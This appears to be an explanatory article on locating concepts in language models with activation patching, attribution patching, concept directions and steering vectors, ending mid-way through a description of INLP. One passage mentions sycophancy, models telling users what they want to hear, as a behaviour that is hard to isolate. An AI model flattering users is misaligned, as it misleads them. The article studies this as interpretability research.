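# Locating Concepts in Language Models with Activation Directions and Counterfactual Interventions

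## Hidden states, components and counterfactual prompts

A language model predicts text one piece at a time. For each input, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states or activations, and uses them to make its prediction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a trained network computes with these numbers. One of their basic tasks is localisation, which means finding which parts of a model carry a concept or cause a behaviour. A concept here is a property of the text or of the model's response that people can name, such as positive sentiment, plural number or verse. A behaviour is a measurable feature of the output, such as a preference for one word over another.

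When a language model completes a favourable film review with the word "great", some of its components carry the information that the review is positive. The older way to find these components is to write a second prompt without the concept of positive sentiment and copy activations from it into the model's run on the original prompt. A newer way is to edit the activations directly, along a direction in activation space that tracks the concept. Both methods depend on the model's architecture.

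### Components and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position on its own. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel.

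No layer overwrites the vector it receives. It adds its output to it, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream. After $L$ layers the residual stream at position $i$ is

$$x_i^{(L)} = x_i^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_h a_i^{\ell,h} + m_i^{\ell}\Big),$$

where $x_i^{(0)}$ is the embedding, $a_i^{\ell,h}$ the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_i^{\ell}$ the output of that layer's MLP. At the last position a final matrix turns the total into one score per word in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called the softmax converts them into probabilities. Heads, attention layers and MLPs all write to the stream, and "component" will mean any of them.

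Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that, because of this sum, the stream does no processing of its own, and whatever a component adds to it stays there until a later component removes it. If a layer-5 head writes "this is positive" into the stream, a researcher may still find it in layer 20, but its presence there is little evidence of which component wrote it.

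The same work separates the two jobs of an attention head. Up to a scaling constant, the head's output at position $i$ is

$$a_i = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big((W_Q x_i)^{\top} W_K x_j\big).$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ form the QK (query-key) circuit, which determines how much weight the head gives each earlier position $j$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the OV (output-value) circuit, which determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. In the review, one head might have a QK circuit that puts most of its weight on the adjective and an OV circuit that copies the adjective's sentiment to the end of the sentence. A concept can therefore affect a head by changing which positions it attends to or what it copies from them.

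The separation has odd consequences in small models. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single head which makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely, because separate matrices determine which source word the head attends to and what effect that word has. They analyze only transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and report much less success with MLPs. In a deep model the two circuits also interact, since what one head copies in layer 3 can change where another attends in layer 10.

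### Activation patching

To locate the sentiment, take the prompts "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible", and add ". I" to each so that the next word gives the opinion away. A competent model should favour "loved" after the first and "hated" after the second. The usual measure of such a preference is the logit difference, the score of one answer token minus the score of its rival:

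$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{loved}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{hated}).$$

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to the alternatives. A component that only signals "a verb comes next" raises both logits, so its effect cancels out in the difference. The logit difference is also nearly linear in the residual stream, so each component's contribution adds to it. By contrast, they say that adding 2 to one logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

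Activation patching then goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the "terrible" prompt and store the output of every component at every token position.
2. Run it on the "great" prompt and note the logit difference. Suppose it is +3.
3. Run the "great" prompt again, but when the computation reaches one chosen component, overwrite its output with the stored one. All later layers recompute from the altered stream.
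4. Note the logit difference again. If it has dropped to +1, the replacement cost two units of preference for "loved".
5. Undo the replacement and go on to the next component.

The change in step 4 is the component's indirect effect. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, write it as

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x \mid \mathrm{do}(n \leftarrow n(x')))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x)\big),$$

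where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ the output measure, $x$ the original prompt, $x'$ the second one, and $n(x')$ the activation of component $n$ on that second prompt. The "do" marks an intervention: $n$ takes the new value by force and not because the input changed. In the example $I(n) = 1 - 3 = -2$. In practice researchers average over many prompt pairs.

The second prompt is a counterfactual prompt, and the transplanted value is a counterfactual activation. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues for using "counterfactual" broadly, for any activation that a component would not take on the given input without intervention. Under this definition, the value need not come from a second prompt.

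The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates a treatment's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug may affect an illness directly but also cause headaches, and the aspirin patients take for the headaches may affect the illness too. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Their treatment is a change of word in the prompt, and a neuron or an attention head takes the place of the aspirin. Zhang and Nanda (2024) cite them for the technique in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

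They studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They measured a neuron's indirect effect by keeping "nurse" in the prompt and setting the neuron to the value it has under "man". They measured the direct effect by changing the word to "man" and keeping the neuron at its value under "nurse". This kind of analysis suits a model better than a patient, because a model can process the same sentence both with and without the treatment.

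To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used longer sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, and swapped "she" for "he". In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads, changing 10 heads matched the effect of changing all of them, and the first six they selected were in layers 4 and 5. This is good evidence that the effect is concentrated in a few heads, but many of the other 134 heads reduce it, so part of the total cancels out. The intervention replaced only the attention weights, which set how much a head draws from each token, and left the information the head copies unchanged.

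### Restoring and breaking

The procedure above breaks a behaviour by damaging the "great" run. One can also run the "terrible" prompt and insert activations from the "great" run to see which of them restore the preference for "loved". Heimersheim and Nanda call the first procedure noising and the second denoising, and they stress that the two are not symmetric. Noising shows which activations the behaviour needs, while denoising shows which are enough to restore it.

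Suppose the model prefers "loved" only when two heads both carry a positive signal. Breaking either head removes the preference, so this test identifies both. Restoring only one head has no effect, because the other still carries the signal from "terrible". If either head is enough on its own, restoring one at a time identifies both heads, but breaking one at a time has no effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads in real models that do little until another head fails, then make up for most of the loss, about 70% in one study they cite. The measured effect of removing a head may therefore be less than a third of what the head normally contributes.

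Transplanting the output of a late-layer component can restore the whole behaviour even if the component had no part in detecting the sentiment, because it has already received everything that earlier layers computed on the "great" prompt. The logit difference can also mislead. If it is −3 on one prompt and +3 on the other, a patch that breaks the model, making all words equally likely, moves it to 0, which looks like half a recovery. Checking the two logits separately reveals the problem.

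Mueller uses an example from philosophy to illustrate a subtler problem. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Survival depended on ducking, and ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component can influence another component that the output depends on, yet show no effect on the output itself. An earlier analysis of how Pythia-70M, a small open model, handles numbered lists had found a unit for "next in the sequence" but no components that influenced it. Mueller measured effects on that unit instead of on the final prediction, and found detectors for particular numbers and for lists of numbers in lower layers. Measuring indirect effects on the output therefore shows which components the output depends on, but can miss much of how the model computes them.

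### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Patching needs one run of the model per component, which can mean billions of runs. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per token position. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced a method of the same name that replaces nearly all of those runs with an estimate.

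Let $f(a)$ be the logit difference as a function of one component's activation $a$, with the rest of the prompt fixed. Let $a$ be its value on the "great" prompt and $a + \delta$ its value on the "terrible" prompt. The exact indirect effect is $f(a+\delta) - f(a)$, and a Taylor expansion gives

$$f(a+\delta) - f(a) = \nabla f(a)^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \dots,$$

where $\nabla f(a)$ is the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the rest:

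$$\hat{I} = \delta^{\top}\,\nabla f(a).$$

Two forward passes, one per prompt, give $\delta$ for every component. One backward pass, as used in training, gives every gradient. Nanda estimates that this reduces computation by a factor of about 30,000 for all heads at all positions of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

The estimate is only as good as the straight line behind it. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small it worked well for the outputs of heads and of most layers. It worked badly for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP, where the swap is a large change and not a small step. Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which it misses components that matter:

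- A head may put nearly all its weight on one token. The softmax is flat there, so the gradient is close to zero even if the other prompt would move the weight a long way. Their remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only from that point on.
- A component may push the output one way directly and the opposite way through later layers. When the two nearly cancel, a small error in either can wipe out the estimate. They therefore block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute results.

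They worry more about misses than false alarms, which is reasonable because actually patching the top candidates exposes false alarms with little extra work, but nobody goes back to check a component that scored zero.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the second-order term that attribution patching drops, specifically to the curvature in how the rest of the network responds to the patch. This curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They propose adding $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$ back, which can be computed with a second backward pass without writing out $H$. Where $\delta$ is large, they split it into several smaller steps. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.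 In the names task, the model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary".

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

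The correction helps a lot on some tasks but hardly at all on factual recall. On Pythia-410M a single step overshoots and doubles the error. Zhang and Wang also offer a warning score, the size of the second term relative to the first. In GPT-2 it flagged a head that ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved that head up to 12th. By their count, a one-step correction takes two backward passes per head per prompt. Patching a suspect head directly takes one forward pass and involves no approximation, so it is not obvious what advantage the correction has.

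### The trouble with writing pairs

Patching and its gradient approximation trace only the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from the same sentence in Italian shows where the model represents the language, while activations from "The Louvre is in" show where it represents the landmark. In the film pair, patching misses components that register "this is a review" because they behave the same way on both prompts. The prompts also differ in wording as well as sentiment, so a component that tracks only which word appears, "great" or "terrible", will show an effect too. Varying the adjectives helps distinguish such components from those that track sentiment.

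The two prompts should also line up token by token, because otherwise there is no matching position to copy from. The course page *Week 5* from Northeastern University tells students to change only one thing and to keep length and structure the same. It gives "France" and "Germany" as a good pair, and "France" and "The United States of America" as a bad one. Changing only one thing can be difficult. For an exercise on humour, the page pairs "Time flies like an arrow; fruit flies like a banana" with "Time passes like an arrow; fruit falls like a stone", which changes three words and alters more than the humour.

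Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is even harder to isolate with a counterfactual prompt. Deleting the user's opinion changes the prompt's length and removes more than the cue for flattery. Reversing the opinion keeps the length, but the cue remains and only the flattering answer changes. Flattery can also run through a whole reply, so it can't be reduced to a choice between two words. Collecting a few hundred sycophantic replies and a few hundred frank ones is much easier than writing a word-for-word partner for each prompt, and is enough to estimate a concept direction.

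## Finding a concept direction and editing activations along it

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a model represents a high-level concept as a direction in its activation space. If it holds for sentiment, favourable reviews lie towards one end of some direction and hostile reviews towards the other. Moving an activation along that direction changes the sentiment and leaves the language, the topic and everything else alone. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that researchers had used the phrase for at least three different things:

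- Subspace: the vector for "woman" minus the vector for "man" is parallel to "queen" minus "king", and so on for similar pairs.
- Measurement: a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, can read off how likely the concept is.
- Intervention: adding one fixed vector changes the concept without changing other concepts.

Locating a concept requires both measurement and intervention. A researcher measures activations along the direction to find the components that write to it, then edits activations along it to test whether the behaviour depends on it. A vector that works well for measurement may work badly for intervention.

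### A definition from counterfactual pairs

Park and colleagues define a concept as anything that can vary on its own, and specify it by pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For male→female, the pairs include ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen"). They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely regardless of the other's value. Gender and English→French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English→French and English→Russian are not, because a word can't be French and Russian at once.

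Their definitions apply at the very end of the model, where one vector $\lambda(x)$ stands for the prompt $x$ and each possible next word $y$ has its own vector $\gamma(y)$:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y)\big).$$

A vector $\bar\gamma_W$ represents the concept $W$ on the word side if the difference between the two words of every pair is a positive multiple of it. Measurement then follows in one line:

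$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)^{\top}\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\,\lambda(x)^{\top}\bar\gamma_W .$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ may differ from pair to pair, but the direction is the same for all of them.

For prompts, they compare pairs such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Switching from one prompt to the other should change the probability of $W$ but not that of any causally separable concept $Z$. A vector $\bar\lambda_W$ represents $W$ on the prompt side if the difference between the prompts' embeddings, $\lambda_1-\lambda_0$, is a positive multiple of it for every such pair. They prove that $\bar\lambda_W$ has a positive dot product with $\bar\gamma_W$ and a zero dot product with the word-side vector of any separable concept $Z$.

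Adding $c\,\bar\lambda_W$ to $\lambda(x)$ therefore raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by $c\,\alpha\,\bar\lambda_W^{\top}\bar\gamma_W$. It leaves the odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged, as intervention requires.

A concept has two vectors, $\bar\gamma_W$ for reading it and $\bar\lambda_W$ for changing it, which may point in different directions. Training does not determine the angle between them, because replacing every $\gamma$ by $A\gamma$ and every $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}\lambda$, for any invertible matrix $A$, preserves all the model's probabilities but can change the angles between concept vectors. Park and colleagues define a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular and the reading and changing vectors coincide. They estimate this inner product from the model's word vectors and report supporting evidence in LLaMA-2.

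The theory covers only the final vector, but most of the interesting directions are in middle layers. It also requires exactly parallel differences, which real words only approximate. The paper acknowledges that prompt pairs satisfying the definition are difficult to find in practice, so defining a direction by such pairs still leaves the problem of writing good ones.

### Why the best probe may steer badly

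Correlation between concepts is one reason that a direction useful for detecting a concept may not change that concept alone. Park and colleagues imagine a corpus in which French texts are disproportionately about men. A probe for French can gain accuracy by giving some weight to maleness, and steering along the probe's weights would then make texts more male as well as more French.

Probes can also go wrong as steering directions when nothing correlates with the concept. Suppose an activation has two entries,

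$$h = (s + f,\; f),$$

where $s$ is sentiment and $f$ is formality, which varies a lot between texts and is unrelated to sentiment. The best probe has weights $(1,-1)$, because subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the formality and leaves $s$. But favourable and hostile texts differ on average only in the first entry, so the difference between their means points along $(1,0)$. Adding $c\,(1,0)$ raises the sentiment by $c$ and does nothing else. Adding $c\,(1,-1)$ also lowers the formality by $c$.

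In general, let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference between the two class means and $\Sigma_W$ the covariance of activations within the classes. The direction that best separates the classes, relative to their spread, is the Fisher discriminant

$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu .$$

It agrees with $\Delta\mu$ when activations spread equally in all directions, which they don't. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a family of directions that runs from one to the other,

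$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu ,$$

where $\lambda$ is now a number. A small $\lambda$ gives something close to the discriminant and a very large one gives the mean difference. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared all directions at the same side effect, which they measured as the change in the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences. Without that precaution a direction could win simply by disturbing the model more.

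In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe was closer to the discriminant and the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference. The best probe gave a text with the concept a higher score than a text without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27–56% better. That gain disappeared in two of the three models when the probing and steering texts matched, so it is weak evidence for tuning $\lambda$.

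The mean difference is not always the better choice. *How Language Models Choose Sides (2026)* describes steering experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with conflicting instructions, such as to answer both in JSON and in plain text. The mean difference separated the classes best, but adding it raised the success score only from a baseline of 0.132 to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Adding the average of four probes, one per type of conflict, raised the score to 0.530. The better steering direction differed between the two studies, but in both, it was not the direction that separated the classes best.

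### Estimating a direction

Each estimator starts from activations at one layer and one kind of token position, such as the adjective in each film review. Let $P$ be the reviews with the concept, $N$ those without it, and $h_i$ the activation on review $i$. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used five estimators and found that the resulting directions were mostly similar.

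- Difference in means subtracts one average from the other:
$$v \propto \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P} h_i - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i\in N} h_i .$$
It needs labels but no pairing, and the two sets may differ in size.
- Logistic regression fits a probe, $\Pr(\text{positive}\mid h) = 1/(1+e^{-w\cdot h})$, and takes $v = w/\lVert w\rVert$. It needs labels too. With fewer examples than dimensions, many different $w$ usually separate the classes perfectly, and the penalty on large weights decides among them.
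- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of greatest variation around the overall mean $\bar h$:
$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\sum_i \big(u\cdot(h_i-\bar h)\big)^2 .$$
It needs no labels, but the concept has to be the main thing that varies in the data. If the reviews differ more in length than in sentiment, the result may be a length direction.
- Two-means clustering splits the activations into two groups so as to minimise their squared distances from the group centres $c_0$ and $c_1$, and takes $v \propto c_1 - c_0$. It also does without labels, on a similar condition. Neither this method nor PCA determines which end is positive, so someone has to look at a few examples.
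- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the direction that has the largest effect when patched:
$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\sum_{(x,x')}\Big[\mathrm{logit}_u(y') - \mathrm{logit}_u(y)\Big].$$
Here $x$ is a prompt with answer $y$, $x'$ a donor prompt with answer $y'$, and $\mathrm{logit}_u$ the score on $x$ after the donor's projection on $u$ replaces the original one. DAS needs matched prompts, known answers and gradients through the model.

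Unlike the other four methods, which use only the distribution of activations, DAS optimises a direction for its effect on the model's behaviour. A good score on the training task is therefore no evidence that the model ordinarily uses that direction, because editing along it may produce the same output through a different mechanism.

A few hundred examples are usually enough to get a stable difference-in-means vector, though a stable vector is not necessarily useful. For his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) computed vectors for 36 datasets from subsets of various sizes. Most vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs.

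Researchers can find candidate directions without first choosing a concept by training a sparse autoencoder. This small network learns to rebuild each activation $h$ as a fixed vector $b$ plus a weighted sum of a few directions $d_k$ from a large dictionary, $h \approx b + \sum_k f_k(h)\,d_k$, with most of the strengths $f_k$ equal to zero. Researchers then look at the texts on which $f_k$ is large and try to name $d_k$. The dictionary depends on the texts used to train it and may contain no single entry for the concept under study.

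### Five ways to edit an activation

Take an activation with three entries and a unit concept direction:

$$h = (3,\,1,\,2), \qquad v = (0.6,\,0.8,\,0).$$

The projection of $h$ on $v$ is $v\cdot h = 1.8 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.6$. All five edits change this number to some target $t$ and leave the perpendicular part of $h$ as it was:

$$h' = h + (t - v\cdot h)\,v .$$

Suppose texts without the concept have an average projection of 0.5, and one donor prompt has a projection of −1. The edits then give these results.

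| Edit | New projection $t$ | Edited activation | What stands for absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | 0 | (1.44, −1.08, 2) | nothing along $v$ |
| Setting to the concept-absent mean | 0.5 | (1.74, −0.68, 2) | the usual value without the concept |
| Directional patching | −1 | (0.84, −1.88, 2) | the value on one donor prompt |
| Reflection | −2.6 | (−0.12, −3.16, 2) | an equally strong opposite |
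| Adding $-4v$ | −1.4 | (0.6, −2.2, 2) | a fixed step away from the original |

Ablation sets the activation along the direction to zero, which represents the concept's absence only if texts without the concept average close to zero. In the example they average 0.5, so ablation is harmless. If texts without the concept averaged 10 and texts with it averaged 12, ablation would move the activation far outside the range the model normally produces, and a drop in the behaviour could result from damage to the model rather than from removing the concept.

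Setting the projection to the concept-absent mean avoids this but requires a reference sample of texts that lack the concept. If the sample mixes positive and negative reviews, for example, the mean is a half-positive value rather than an absence of positivity. The edit also gives every text the same projection, so it erases differences of degree along with the concept.

Directional patching at least sets the projection onto $v$ to a value the model produced on a real prompt, but the model may never produce that value together with the rest of $h$. The method also requires a donor prompt, which brings back the wording differences and alignment problems of ordinary patching. However, only differences along $v$ carry over, so an accidental change of topic does less harm.

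Reflection assumes that the concept has two opposite poles at equal distances from zero. That may suit sentiment, but verse has no clear opposite, and for such concepts a reflected activation has no obvious interpretation. If the midpoint $m$ between the two class means isn't zero, it makes more sense to reflect about $m$, using $t = 2m - v\cdot h$.

Adding a steering vector shifts an activation by a fixed amount instead of moving it to a target value. The step of −4 takes this activation from 2.6 to −1.4, but it would take one at 0.5 to −3.5. Researchers choose the strength by trial, often by raising it until the text starts to deteriorate. Tigges and colleagues used this edit to turn favourable film reviews hostile. They were wary of producing off-distribution activations, but were somewhat reassured that the completions changed smoothly as the strength grew.

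Some methods edit the whole residual stream, while others edit only the output of one component, as localisation requires. The edited output is then used as the counterfactual activation, and the rest of the patching procedure stays the same.

Erasure methods such as INLP and LEACE go further than these edits and try to remove all the information about a concept that a linear probe could detect, which can require removing more than one direction.

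### Tracing the projection to the components that wrote it

Because the residual stream is a sum, the projection of the whole is the sum of the projections of its parts:

$$v\cdot h = \sum_c v\cdot u_c ,$$

where $u_c$ is the output of component $c$. The number $v\cdot u_c$ is the component's direct contribution to the direction. Suppose three components, A, B and C, wrote all of $h$. The table sets their contributions on this text beside invented averages for texts without the concept.

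| Component | Output | Contribution | Average without the concept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| B | (0.5, 0, 1) | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | (1.5, 0, 1) | 0.9 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Sum | (3, 1, 2) | 2.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

A makes the largest contribution, but its contribution is the same on every text, so it provides no information about the concept. C accounts for about three quarters of the difference, and B accounts for the rest. Comparing contributions with and without the concept is an easy precaution, since it only needs averages that most researchers have already computed.

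Even the difference is not a causal effect. Suppose A is in an early layer and C is in a later one. Ablating A's output along $v$ turns (1, 1, 0) into (0.16, −0.12, 0) and lowers the total from 2.6 to 1.2 if nothing else changes. But C may have been copying A's signal, in which case C's 0.9 disappears too and the total falls to 0.3. Or C may be a backup that now writes 2.3 instead of 0.9, which returns the total to 2.6. The sum over outputs before the intervention is the same in all three cases, so it can't be used to predict which total will result.

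Direct contributions also miss any component that acts through another one. An early head might write nothing along $v$ and yet determine which word C attends to. Later layers may also never use the direction, in which case writing along it doesn't affect the output. Direct contributions are useful for choosing which components to examine, but finding out what a component causes requires editing its output and running the rest of the model.

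### Testing whether a direction encodes the concept

All of this presupposes that $v$ tracks the concept and not something that happened to go with it in the training examples. Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, an organisation that aims to audit AI models, describes a test based on patching in a post on the Alignment Forum. If a direction encodes gender at some layer, the activation there splits into two parts,

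$$h(x) = c(x) + \mathrm{rest}(x),$$

where $c(x)$ lies along $v$ and depends only on gender, and $\mathrm{rest}(x)$ is perpendicular to it and depends on everything else. Now take "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". The two rests should be the same. Putting the first prompt's $c$ into the second prompt's activation should therefore make the model answer as it does on the first.

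Fabien scores a patch's success on a logarithmic scale. If the answer has probability $10^{-2}$ on the first prompt and $10^{-4}$ on the second, a patch that brings it to $10^{-3}$ scores 50%.

A high score on prompts like the training ones means little, because the direction may only swap one pronoun for another. Fabien estimated gender directions in GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, from simple prompts in which "She took" leads to "her" and "He took" to "his". The tests included prompts of quite different kinds:

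- "Her favorite color is" and "His favorite color is", with "pink" or "blue" as the answer;
- "Arden loves to dance, but" and "Arden loves to fight, but", where the pronoun is the answer and not the clue;
- sentences in French, although all the training examples were in English.

Ordinary probes failed, doing almost as badly as the difference between the output vectors for "she" and "he". RLACE and Fabien's own Causal Direction Extraction did better on the distant tests. RLACE looks for the direction whose removal most hampers linear classifiers, while Causal Direction Extraction optimises the patching result, much as DAS does.

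The test requires pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, since any other difference lowers the score of even a good direction. A direction that carried several other concepts along with gender would still pass, so Fabien repeats the patch on unrelated prompts about politics and facts, where the patch should have no effect. A direction that works only at the first or last layer is probably swapping tokens, while one that works in the middle layers is more likely to carry something abstract.

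Fabien later added a note to the post that reported weaker results. The method did much worse on ordinary web text with swapped names and pronouns, where ablating the mean difference still worked reasonably well. Ablating the gender direction also did not consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks. The distant tests were evidently not distant enough to reveal these problems, but they did reveal the failure of ordinary probes, which a test on more sentences like "She took" could well have missed.

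### When steering vectors are unreliable

A direction can have the intended effect on average but fail on many individual texts. Braun studied Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, he computed a mean difference from 250 pairs, added it to the activations and measured the change in the logit difference between the two answers on 500 other questions. The preference moved the wrong way on about a third of all questions. This share ranged from 3% on some datasets to 50% on others, the share expected from a vector with no consistent effect.

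Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets would steer well. One is directional agreement, the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the average difference. When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, so their average is much shorter than the individual differences. A typical difference was about twice as long as the average vector on the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long on the least steerable. If all the differences were equally long, these ratios would correspond to mean cosines of about 0.5 and below 0.25.

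The other predictor is the distance between the two classes along the steering vector, relative to their spread. Braun also projected the activations onto a Fisher discriminant and found that the classes no longer overlapped, even for a dataset that steered badly. This is unsurprising, because he fitted the discriminant to the same 1,000 activations he projected, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions some direction will nearly always separate any two groups of so few points.

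Braun tried to improve steering by changing the training prompts, using explicit instructions, worked examples, or both. The seven kinds of prompt gave quite different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but no kind was clearly better. Datasets that were hard to steer with one kind were mostly hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that many behaviours aren't well approximated by a single direction.

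Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, dispute this, arguing that a useful direction often exists but earlier studies missed it because they fixed the layer and strength in advance. They searched over both for 20 concepts in three models, using a language model to judge the results. The best layer varied widely by concept, but it tended to be one where the activation differences between contrasting prompts agreed in direction just before the model began its answer. Searching only the 15 layers with the most agreement cut the average number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2, with almost no loss in quality. Results were noticeably worse in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept.

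They also distinguish two kinds of disagreement among the directions they get from five pairs of contrasting prompts on each of 100 questions per concept. In the first, the five pairs give different directions for the same question, which better prompts can fix. In the second, the pairs give similar directions within each question, but the direction changes from one question to the next. They measure this change with granularity, the average similarity within a question divided by the average similarity over all pairs. A value near 1 means that one direction works for all questions. Higher granularity was associated with a lower best score (a correlation of −0.46) and a longer search.

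That result supports much of Braun's point. If the direction rotates from question to question, no choice of layer or strength will make one vector fit them all, and Robertson and colleagues find that better averaging helps little in such cases. Their scores are averages over answers, so they do not show whether fewer individual answers move the wrong way. Still, their results establish that a failure at one layer and one strength is weak evidence against a concept direction. Anyone using directions for localisation should search over layers before concluding that a concept has no direction.

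Successful steering has a problem of its own, because many vectors may produce the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the linear approximation

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v ,$$

where $o$ is the vector of logits and $J$ the matrix of its derivatives with respect to $h$. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v + v_0$ steers exactly as $v$ does, to this order. In two models and five traits, including formality and sentiment, adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 made little difference to the traits that classifiers detected in the output.

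The experiments are less convincing than the algebra. A random vector of length 1 may be small compared with the steering vector and the activation. For sentiment in Llama, a mean difference and a principal component also scored about the same, although their cosine similarity was −0.54. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as striking evidence that the two are equivalent, but perhaps neither was steering much, since they point in largely opposite directions and left the output equally positive. The matrix $J$ also changes with the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may well have an effect on another.

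The algebra still matters for localisation. Suppose that the later layers ignore the third entry of $h$ in the worked example. Then $(0.6, 0.8, 1)$ steers just as well as $v$, but the contributions of A, B and C along it are 1.4, 1.3 and 1.9, instead of 1.4, 0.3 and 0.9 along $v$. B's contribution more than quadruples and C's overtakes A's, purely because B and C both write to the ignored entry. Ablating just that entry of their outputs would reveal the mistake, because the model's answer would not change.

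## Grammar in BERT: erasing and reversing a feature

Researchers were already editing activations along learned directions in 2020, and much of that early work concerned grammar in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT reads a whole sentence at once and learns by filling in hidden words using the words on both sides. In "The skater that the officers love ___ happy", it should fill the blank with "is". The standard version, BERT-base, has 12 layers, and its activations have 768 entries.

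Researchers usually tested whether such a model represented grammar by training a probe, a separate classifier, on its activations, and probes did very well. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, trained a linear probe that assigned 92% of words to the right part of speech out of 12. But a probe may pick up information that no later layer of BERT uses. An activation that identifies the word "table" also indicates that the word is probably a noun, whether or not BERT's predictions depend on its part of speech. Testing whether they do requires changing that information and measuring the effect on the predictions.

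### Erasing a feature by repeated projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar et al., 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove attributes such as gender from activations. For a feature with two values, INLP works as follows.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature, and scale its weights to a unit vector $w_1$.
2. Remove the part of every activation that lies along $w_1$, by multiplying by $P_1 = I - w_1w_1^{\top}$.
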